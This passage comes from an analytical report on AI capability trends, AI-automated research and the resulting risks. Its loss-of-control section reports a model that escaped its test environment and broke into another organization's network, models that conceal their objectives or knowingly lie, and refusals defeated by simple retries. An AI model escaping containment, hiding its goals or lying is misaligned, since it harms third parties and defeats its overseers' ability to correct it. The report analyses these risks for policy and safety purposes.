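The curve has the form p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k), where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model succeeds at 50% of two-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks, but it reaches 99% only on tasks of about 73 seconds or less. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, partly because it would need many very short tasks to measure them.

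METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the current set of 228 tasks in January. On this set, the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Since 2019, it has doubled about every seven months. Training compute doubles about every 158 days, so horizons have grown somewhat faster than compute since 2023.

| Model | Released | ECI | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
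|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 129 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 142 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

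The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The others are METR's figures from January. The most recent are probably a little high, because METR (2026) later fixed a modeling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to about a quarter.

The main problem is the wide interval in the last row. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than twelve times the bottom, a gap of about 16 months of progress at a doubling every 131 days. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those. Once a model can do most of the long tasks, its horizon depends on a handful of results and some guesses about how long the tasks take people. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

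The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical experts. Counting the testers' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

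Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI models as tasks that take half an hour, so a small improvement can raise a model's time horizon from two minutes to half an hour. Between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon grew 12-fold in nine months, and much of that growth fell within this range, which may make the speed-up since 2024 look larger than it was. Above half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with task length, so the later growth is less likely to be overstated in this way.

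METR has since added far longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, says that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the models' abilities in AI research are increasingly hard to measure, even with the new tasks.

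### Checkable tasks and open-ended work

The models are much weaker at work that no computer can score. In one of METR's new tasks, the models designed evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, the models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Training probably explains much of the difference. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for success, which is easy to supply when tests can check code, but hard when the task is to choose a research direction that may take a year to produce results.

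Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its own index, the ECI. A model can fall short of this demanding standard and still save people a lot of time, but the test shows that even the models with the highest ECI scores can't yet be depended on to work as an employee would.

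Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolated benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Some forecasters estimate time horizons for the newest models from their ECI scores. In the table, Opus 4.6 scores 26 points higher than GPT-4o, and its time horizon is about seven doublings longer. At that rate of 3.6 points per doubling, Claude Fable 5 would have a horizon of roughly 50 hours. Naam compared such estimates, at 80% reliability, with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their internal use of AI. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

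Errors in the human times can't fully explain gaps that large, but the gaps depend on extrapolating METR's results beyond the range that METR trusts. The companies' figures also cover different work from METR's tasks. Real projects draw on earlier conversations and familiarity with a codebase, which METR's tasks are designed not to require.

People who expect rapid progress can accept most of this and treat the gap as a delay. METR found that horizons in other fields were growing at similar exponential rates, from different starting points. If real work followed the same trend, a 33-fold gap would close in about 22 months. Recent forecasts have also tended to be too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by year's end. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded that the forecast was much too conservative.

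Naam, however, finds that the gap is widening. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations did. If that continues, practical abilities will fall further behind test scores, and forecasts based on the scores will become less accurate. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to settle the question. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, told MIT Technology Review that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

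The gap is less reassuring for some dangers than for others. An attack on a computer system either works or fails, so developers can train models on it as they do on mathematics. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra got the maximum score on ExploitBench. A harmful project that depended on months of good judgment would be harder for today's models to carry out alone.

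## What happens to the trend if AI automates AI research

Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR guesses that AI caused most of the speed-up. A better model can do more of the research that produces the next model, so the next model arrives sooner and can do even more. If this feedback is strong enough, capability could start to grow much faster than spending.

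### A simple model of the feedback

Research can improve algorithmic efficiency without more chips. Suppose AI systems did all of this research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time efficiency doubled, the same chips could run twice as many of these systems, so research would go twice as fast. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each doubling takes more work than the one before.

The outcome depends on a number called r, which is how many times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. To double efficiency once more, the researchers need 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last doubling took, and they work twice as fast. So

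time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives these results:

| r | Time for the fifth doubling | Time for all five (a 32-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 years | 15.5 years |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 3.6 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.25 | 3.4 months | 1.9 years |
| 2 | 1.5 months | 1.4 years |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. With r at 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in under two years, which can't happen. Presumably r would fall as the best methods approached whatever limits exist. Progress also wouldn't fade to nothing with r below 1 if developers kept buying chips. With r at 0.5, efficiency would eventually grow as fast as the stock of chips.

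Dividing past doublings of efficiency by past doublings of research input gives a rough estimate of r. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency grew 2.8-fold a year, which is about 1.5 doublings (range 0.85 to 2.4). Research input is harder to measure because it combines people and computers. If it doubled every year, r was about 1.5 (0.85 to 2.4). If it quadrupled every year, as OpenAI's computing power has done recently, r was about 0.7 (0.4 to 1.2). Both ranges include 1, so past growth can't show whether r is above or below 1.

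Formal forecasts have been about as inconclusive. A model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 51% chance that improvements in AI's research judgment alone could keep progress accelerating. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) noted that some economic models predict many years of progress within months.

### Experiments need chips

The main objection to this model is that researchers have to test their ideas to build a better AI system, and testing takes compute. Experiments already used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If a company suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of their ideas would be waiting to be tested, and its spending on chips would still determine how fast it progressed.

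*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple formula in which research output grows with the square root of both labor and experimental compute. Ten times the labor then produces only about 3.2 times the output. In the model above, this raises the r needed for progress to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips from 1 to 2, which is near the top of the more generous range. Experiments could limit progress even more than this formula implies. If they took up half of a project's time and could not be shortened, even infinitely fast researchers would only double its speed.

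One reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a test that needed 100 chips now needs 50, the same data center can run twice as many tests. If the compute needed for every experiment fell in proportion to efficiency gains, the threshold would drop back to 1. But some methods show their value only at large scale, as Davidson pointed out, and a developer can't test those on a small model.

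A second reply is that AI researchers could get more out of each experiment by choosing better ones. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight research tasks, such as choosing training data. The tested model described experiments in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it on a single H100 and reported the results, so differences in coding skill between the tested models didn't matter. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time. Twenty-four human experts also attempted the tasks, with the same coding model and limits, but they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt was the standard for comparison.

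If an expert needed 40 chip-hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's compute multiplier was 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as an average expert attempt. The leading models' multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Relative to the experts' scores, the models' final scores doubled about every 15 months throughout, with no acceleration. Both findings can be right, because extra experiments add little late in an attempt, so a slightly better researcher can match the expert's final result much sooner. Saving chip time helps with the compute shortage, but the final scores are a better guide to the quality of the resulting research. The tasks were also easy to check and gave quick feedback, which favors the models.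 Choices that work well on one chip may not carry over to a run on 100,000.

Specialists disagree widely about how tight the bottleneck is. They express this as the increase in researchers' speed that would double overall progress:

- Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about 5-fold.
- Cotra estimates about 10-fold. Training compute would still be growing at its old rate, so doubling overall progress means improving methods about 2 to 3 times as fast. (With compute growing 5-fold a year and methods 3-fold, it would be about 3.5 times.) Squaring that to allow for the shortage of experimental compute gives 4 to 9. Cotra rounds up to 10 because faster research uses up easy ideas sooner.
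- Anthropic's own earlier estimate, which Redwood Research disputes, was roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40-fold if the observed figure was 4.

Anthropic's staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12-fold from its internal models. This would be more than enough by the first two estimates and far too little by the third. People often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and output is also hard to interpret. According to METR (2026), an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic could mean that AI made coding at least 23 times faster and researchers moved most of the time they saved to other bottlenecks. It could also mean that the speed-up was much smaller, but extra code was valuable enough that researchers chose to produce a lot of it.

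### Evidence from inside the companies

Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was on a scale developed by Epoch AI.

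More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and Claude, and Claude did none of it fully autonomously. The increase since February is too large to dismiss as noise, but the ratings are not independent, because a model was rating its own company's use of that same model. The measure is also a poor guide to the speed of research. If Claude led the easiest quarter of the work and people still did the hardest part at the old pace, the next model might not arrive much sooner.

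METR's assessment comes closer to measuring the speed of progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

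METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. This is the most direct evidence against the compute objection, but not a complete answer to it. Anthropic's spending on everything except serving customers rose about fivefold in the year to mid-2026, and some of that presumably paid for more experiments. METR also thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. It found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

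The speed-up is harder to see from outside the AI companies. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times the earlier rate, and Epoch AI's own index was still rising at a steady rate in November. Part of the difference comes from unreleased models. As Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could fit a single jump, at Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate, but the internal models don't fit that pattern.

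Readers can't check METR's conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the company's trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organizational investment, which fits the compute objection.

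Seven weeks after the first Gemini 4 release, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he told the Financial Times that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the models' quality and fast release schedule. Google had released four versions between October 13 and November 18. Kavukcuoglu didn't suggest that the process ran without people. An interview is weaker evidence than an internal measurement, and four releases in five weeks could partly reflect how Google chose to package its work. The two statements may also describe different months, which could matter because AI's share of the work at Anthropic changed a great deal between February and August.

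### How soon, according to forecasters

METR's findings led the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, to shorten its timelines sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI good enough that a leading company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

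They calculate from METR's figures that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Several methods then give dates for the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automation | Late 2027 |
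| Extend staff members' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods share much of their evidence, so an error at Anthropic or METR could shift several dates at once. The earliest date, February, is also the least reliable. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, so the February date depends on a small set of runs that the group had considered unlikely. The date moved later when the group also required those runs to match a smaller speed-up in May. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they published quickly and haven't worked out why the model was wrong.

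The same group expected much slower progress earlier in the year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which the group later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the step from full automation of coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Leaving aside any help from AI, the group expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay it further. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed the forecast in August.

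Other analysts have reasons to expect slower change. Epoch AI compared several curves with past capability scores and found that two separate straight lines predicted held-out data better than a single accelerating curve. This fits a one-time gain from reasoning models better than self-reinforcing progress, although the analysis predates most of the period that METR studied. Naam's argument that benchmarks exaggerate practical ability also applies here, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and much of research consists of deciding what to work on. Anthropic itself has described a future in which the trend stalls, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

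Some of the more cautious predictions have already proved too low. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. There is now fairly good evidence of a substantial speed-up at Anthropic. It is much less certain whether the speed-up will compound, because that depends on r and on the supply of compute for experiments, and the best data on both are confidential.

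### Why spending would stop giving early warning

A regulator who had tracked only Anthropic's training compute over the past year would have expected about one year's worth of progress, but the company made about two years' worth. The error could be far larger if r were well above 1. In the model with r at 2, efficiency improves 32-fold in 17 months on the same chips. At the earlier estimate of 12 index points per tenfold gain in effective compute, this would add about 18 points, nearly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

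Regulators could still use investment to identify which companies to watch, since running huge numbers of automated researchers takes a lot of chips, but they couldn't use it to tell when those companies' models were about to become much more capable. For that they'd need information from inside the developers: test scores for unreleased models, the share of research that AI leads, and how much compute goes to experiments. Rules that limit the speed of automated research would depend on the same information.

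Developers currently decide how much evidence about automated AI research to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns that this evidence comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures, and that an extreme acceleration in AI progress may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Anthropic publishes more than most developers, and says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff. But partway through a visit by METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

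Even a developer that looks for the warning signs can be late to recognize them. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold, which is met when overall progress is twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by then. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed it.

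## How rising capability changes the possible harm

The harm to expect from an AI model over a year depends on how many times people use it, how likely each use is to cause harm, and how much damage follows when one does:

expected harm = number of uses × probability of harm per use × average damage

Suppose a model handles 10 billion requests a year, one in 10 million goes badly wrong, and the average damage is $100,000. That comes to 1,000 incidents and $100 million in damage a year. The next version makes serious mistakes a tenth as often, so people use it five times as much and put it in charge of more important systems, where a mistake does four times as much damage. Expected harm doubles to $200 million a year, because there are now 500 incidents averaging $400,000 each.

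Rising capability can raise or lower the chance that a use causes harm, the damage per incident, and the amount of use. Better models make fewer mistakes, but their users check them less, and people who want to do harm are more likely to succeed with them. Damage per incident rises when a model can finish an attack that its predecessor could only begin, but falls when defenders use the same model to find and repair weaknesses first. Use generally grows as models improve, but a developer that considers a model dangerous can limit access to it. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to its GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The limit seems to have been brief, because by October Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

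The formula treats incidents as separate, but millions of copies of one model share the same flaws and can fail together. It also gives the same result for a million thefts of $1,000 and a single disaster that costs $1 billion, though no government would treat them alike. The number of attempts matters a great deal in cyberattacks. In biology, the main worry is the damage from a single success. For loss of control, it is the probability, which nobody can yet estimate well.

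### Cyberattack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks on their own. Taking over one network, called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI describes Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, as among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. Nobody tried to stop the intruder in these simulations, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so a good result doesn't guarantee success against a well-defended company.

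Firefox's developers often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. Anyone who reads the code can try to work out what flaw it repairs and attack people who don't have the update yet. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled test of this on six Firefox releases. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on all six for about $1,000 each, and each attack would have needed only one click from a victim. Nobody was harmed, but Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

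Attackers have also used such tools against real targets. AI did almost all the work in a large espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in late 2025, according to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). In August 2026, Axios reported that researchers at the security firm Dream had found attackers using open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that AI was making threats faster, larger and more sophisticated. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency added that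 the methods weren't new and that good security practice would stop nearly all of them.

Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, compared polls that Epoch AI and the survey company Ipsos ran in June and September 2026, and found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. The polls are good evidence against a large increase, but they could easily miss a smaller one. An October wave of Epoch AI's polling had 2,015 respondents (Epoch AI, 2026). With samples of that size, if 10% of adults had reported an incident in June, the September figure would have had to reach about 12%, an increase of about 5 million people, to stand out from sampling error.

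AI-assisted crime is also harder to notice because ordinary crime is already common. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) found that about nine in ten US adults had encountered a cyberattack or scam attempt, and that 17% had lost money to a scam.

The polls and the official reports are largely compatible. The polls asked individuals, while many of the attacks that worry governments hit organizations, whose customers may learn of a break-in months later or never. The polls also ended in September, about when the British agency says the rise began. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical software flaws disclosed in October that became known as "Black October". Lambert thought the strain on emergency responders looked like "the system working", since more people were repairing software. Whether a disclosed flaw leads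 to harm depends on who acts first, the people repairing it or the people exploiting it.

The security specialists in CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) argue that familiar controls can largely contain the threat. That is plausible for organizations that apply those controls, but the Firefox result suggests that they will have to install updates much faster than most organizations do now.

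### Biological misuse

Unlike in computer security, the worst single incident in biology could kill enormous numbers of people, and defenders can't send out a patch. Most of the 2026 evidence comes from tests. The nonprofit SaferAI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the "dual-use" biology tasks, which could serve medicine or weapons.

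These results do not test the most important step, which is whether a model that answers hard questions about viruses can enable an amateur to grow one. Growing a virus also takes equipment, materials and practical skill. Working biologists now report using language models almost as much as specialized AI tools, according to Bogaart and colleagues, but mostly for jobs such as reviewing literature, writing and coding. There is no publicly known biological attack in which an AI model played an important part. This is mildly reassuring at best, because biological attacks were extremely rare before AI, and we would expect a few years without one even if the risk had doubled.

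The most worrying biological tools may take little compute to train. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training the protein-prediction system AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP, a millionth of the 10^26 FLOP that Anderljung and colleagues suggested as a threshold for regulation. Pilz and colleagues still expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but similar specialized tools could help someone design a pathogen. They also doubt that better models would be enough for defense, since even a very capable protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They suggest controlling the physical steps instead, by restricting laboratory equipment and having DNA synthesis companies screen orders.

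### Loss of control

A developer loses control of a model when the model acts against the developer's intentions and people can't readily stop it. For this to happen, the model must be able to get past the barriers around it, and it must try to do so.

The best evidence on the first is a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Booz Allen, an AI model found previously unknown vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into another organization's live network. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services and gains from alarm about such events, but the incident involved harm as well as capability, because the network's owner had not agreed to take part.

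The breakout is weaker evidence that a model might hide a lasting goal of its own and keep resisting correction. A model that breaks out while pursuing a task it was given has shown poor judgment and was badly contained. Both problems are serious, but a model with a hidden goal that kept resisting correction would be much harder to stop. Anthropic's warning to investors that its models have become better at concealing their objectives bears more directly on that possibility. So does a remark by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, whom Prospect quotes as telling the New York Times that current models lie and probably know that what they are saying is false.

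No known incident has come close to a catastrophe. METR considered the risk from Anthropic's mid-July models low, but usage is growing fast. When a company runs thousands of copies of a model day and night, a breakout that happens once in a million tasks can happen every week.

### How dangerous abilities spread

Pilz and colleagues studied what happens as better chips and algorithms make training cheaper. They describe two effects:

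- The access effect: a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it.
- The performance effect: a given budget buys more performance each year, so those with the largest budgets reach new levels first.

An image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 reportedly cost $5 to match in 2021. The trends described earlier allow a rough estimate for frontier models. If methods become 3 times as efficient each year and chips provide 1.49 times as much performance per dollar, the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls about 4.5-fold a year. Matching a $500 million model would then cost about $110 million after one year, $25 million after two and under $6 million after three. A developer that kept spending $500 million would meanwhile be far ahead, and the leading developers' budgets are growing.

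The leading developers therefore tend to discover each new dangerous capability first, and others reach it later. Pilz and colleagues see this head start as an opportunity for defense, because the developer with the best model can look for software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. The advantage shrinks if improvement stops mattering beyond some level. Once a model can reliably break into a certain kind of system, for example, a better model adds little, and followers catch up. Even then, a leader could deploy far more copies of its model for defense.

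The basic model leaves out two factors with opposite effects. Frontier developers have largely stopped publishing their methods, so followers don't get every improvement and may fall further behind. But a developer can publish an AI model's parameters, or a thief can steal them, and the next user pays nothing for training.

Running a model is getting cheaper too. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If hacking follows the general trend, an attack that needs $1,000 of computing today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. AISI's prices are broadly consistent with this. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12, a 2.5-fold fall that is close to what the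 13-fold rate predicts. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was far below the trend, at $0.28 per task compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. Cheaper attempts mostly raise the number of uses in the formula. A criminal who could afford to attack one company can now attack a hundred, and has a better chance of finding one that has missed an update.

### How long a safeguard holds

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can train it to refuse harmful requests, monitor what people ask and ban those who misuse it. These safeguards stop working once someone releases an open-weight model with the same abilities. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI got round the refusals by trying again a few times.

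The protection therefore lasts about as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In July 2026, AISI put the lag in hacking at 4 months on short tasks and just under 7 months on simulated networks, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. Lyptus Research estimated a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models of March and April.

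The lag grows by a month every month until someone releases a better open model. In August, when Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3, the same comparison would have given a lag of four or five months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also caution that some of the scores depend on only a few tests.

It wasn't clear in July whether open models could repeat the large jump that closed models made in April, but by December they had come close. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published in November, did about as well as a closed model from June on three new networks with stronger security, though neither completed the hardest one. Open models are somewhat less far behind in general ability. Their average lag since January is four months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*,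 and Kimi K3.1 Pro's is 93 days, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a rule that bound only American developers would lengthen the lag by about three months at most.

Suppose a leading developer releases a model with a dangerous new hacking ability on January 1, and its safeguards work perfectly. At a lag of 4–7 months, anyone who can rent a suitable server will have the same ability without safeguards between May and August. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year. If that applies to hacking, the ability will run on a home computer by the following January, and no cloud company will be able to see who is using it. If the developer gave defenders access two months before release, their head start would grow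 from 4–7 months to 6–9 months.

The Decoder reports that the length of hacking task a model can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus estimates that open models lag the best closed models by the same 5.7 months, so open models can handle tasks about half as long. Defenders who use the best models should keep this modest advantage.

The value of a safeguard depends on what defenders do before it stops mattering. In six months, a software company can find and fix thousands of flaws, though it must then persuade customers to install the fixes. Six months is much too short to develop, test and stockpile a vaccine against an unfamiliar disease. The same delay therefore improves safety more in computing than in biology, where it mainly postpones the problem.

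### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the slow pace at which people and organizations change limits AI's effects more than model capabilities do. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find better ways to run them. Kapoor and his colleagues expect rapid progress and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they put less faith in keeping dangerous abilities from spreading. They see making models behave well as only one defense, and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

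The short life of safeguards strengthens the case for resilience. If an ability will be freely available within months, the only lasting protection is resilience, such as faster software updates, screening of DNA orders, and hospitals that can keep working when their computers fail.

Their claim about pace is more open to challenge. It builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI to electricity and the internet. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and considers the need for governance and alignment research extremely urgent. People who expect sudden, severe harm can also point out that the bottlenecks don't slow everyone equally. A hospital needs approval, training and new procedures before it can use a model for diagnosis, while a criminal, or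 a model that has escaped its test environment, can act without them. Slow institutions may then make matters worse by delaying defenders more than attackers.

Institutions have so far slowed the damage from cyberattacks. Models became much better at hacking in April, but American households still reported no clear rise in incidents in September. Kapoor and colleagues would expect this pattern, but it is weak evidence about biology, where one successful attack could do most of the harm at once, possibly without an earlier rise in minor incidents to learn from.

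### Why investment is a poor measure of harm

Investors' estimates of future AI sales are some evidence of how useful the models will be to paying customers, but they leave out harm to other people. If a hacker uses a model to steal someone's savings, the loss doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. Economists call such a cost an externality.

Suppose releasing a model would earn a company $1 billion and carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $50 trillion. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the release is bad for society unless it brings others large benefits. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $100 million and the release looks profitable. The gap between the company's loss and society's is widest for the worst disasters, the kind that insurers might be unable to cover, as Anthropic warned. Lawsuits, reputation and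 the consciences of staff reduce this gap but don't eliminate it. Pilz and colleagues write more cautiously that the industry's incentives may not always favor addressing the most severe risks, and they conclude that governments should scrutinize developers' decisions.

Investment in AI is a poor measure of both its total benefit and its potential harm. Much of the benefit goes to people who never pay the developer, such as patients helped by a discovery. A company could spend billions on a model that makes advertisements and poses little danger, while a harmful tool the size of AlphaFold would cost very little to train. An attacker who uses a downloaded model may spend only $1,000 on an attack, even though someone else spent hundreds of millions to reach that level of ability first.

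Regulators can still use spending to decide which companies to watch, but to estimate the possible harm they need to know what a model can do, who will be able to use it without safeguards six months later, and how well the likely victims can defend themselves.

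## How much assurance a given level of harm calls for

Once a regulator has estimated the harm a model could do, the simplest way to set a safety requirement is to keep the expected loss (the probability of the harm times its size) constant.

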